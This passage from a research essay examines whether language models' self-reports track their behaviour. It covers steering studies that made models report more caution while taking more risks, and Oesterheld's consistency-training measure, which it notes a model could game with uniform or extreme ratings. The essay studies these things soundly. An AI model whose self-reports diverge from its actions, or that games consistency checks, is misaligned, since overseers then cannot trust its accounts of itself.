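where β sets how much of the mixture comes from S. With a plus sign, the model's choices and self-reports moved the same way in 91% of cases. With a minus sign, they moved in opposite ways in 77%, with rates from 69% to 89% across the four models. The researchers could thus make a model report greater caution while it took more risks. They could also make its words and choices agree by combining two nearly unrelated pushes, so agreement between them does not establish that both come from one disposition.

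However, two outputs that researchers can move separately may still vary together in ordinary use. Wang and colleagues found a direction in a different model that changed both risky choices and self-descriptions. Their direction came from choices in many kinds of situation, while each of the steering study's choice-based directions came from a single game. The variety may have helped the direction capture risk in general, much as varied documents helped Slocum and colleagues' models use an implanted claim more widely. To test this, researchers could extract one direction from a single game and another from many games in the same model, then compare their effects on self-report.

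### Rewarding consistency

Developers could also train a model to be consistent. Caspar Oesterheld is exploring this for conceptual questions, such as whether insects are conscious, where there is no agreed answer to reward. People who disagree about insects can still agree that a model should give the same answer to two versions of the same question, and that it should be at least as confident in a claim as in a theory that implies it. Software can check many such relationships automatically. The hope is that a model will become more consistent by thinking the questions through more carefully.

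So far there is only weak evidence that consistency correlates with competence. Oesterheld compared models' ratings of 398 reworded critiques with their ratings of the originals. Less consistent models tended to make more errors in ranking critiques, with a correlation of 0.38 across 32 models. The correlation fell to 0.19 when he included one extremely inconsistent model. He also varied the prompts and sampling settings for single models, and found correlations of 0.24 for GPT-5 Nano and 0.03 for Haiku 3. He did not train any model for consistency in these experiments.

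A model could score well by giving everything the same rating, so Oesterheld's measure takes into account how much the ratings vary:

inconsistency = average of (mean rating of original − mean rating of rewording)² / variance of all ratings

For example, suppose that model A's ratings have a standard deviation of 0.25 and typically change by 0.05 when a critique is reworded. Model B gives nearly everything the same rating, with a standard deviation of 0.01 and a typical change of 0.01. B would seem 25 times as consistent if we compared only the squared changes. Dividing by the variance gives A a score of 0.04 and B a score of 1. Lower scores mean more consistency, so A is more consistent. Oesterheld points out that a model could still improve its score by giving more ratings at the extremes of 0 and 1.

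Even with a perfect measure, training for consistency would make consistency weaker evidence of an attitude. In the congestion-charge example, coherent answers to reversed questions raised the researcher's estimate that the model had an attitude from 20% to 80%, because a model with an attitude had a 0.8 probability of giving them and a model with a habit of agreeing had only a 0.05 probability. If training on reworded questions increased those probabilities to 0.95 and 0.7, the likelihood ratio would fall from 16 to about 1.4, and coherent answers would raise the estimate only from 20% to 25%.

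The training might also give the model an attitude, if it learned to work out a view and apply it widely. That possibility would justify starting with an estimate above 20%, but consistent answers alone could not show that this had happened. Researchers would need a test that the training had not rewarded, such as whether the model's position affected a transport budget it drew up in another session. Kocielnik and colleagues argue that developers should judge such training by whether self-report and behaviour come to depend on the same internal representations, not just by whether they agree. If developers also rewarded agreement between self-report and behaviour, that agreement would become weaker evidence too, and researchers would have to look for it in situations the training had not covered.
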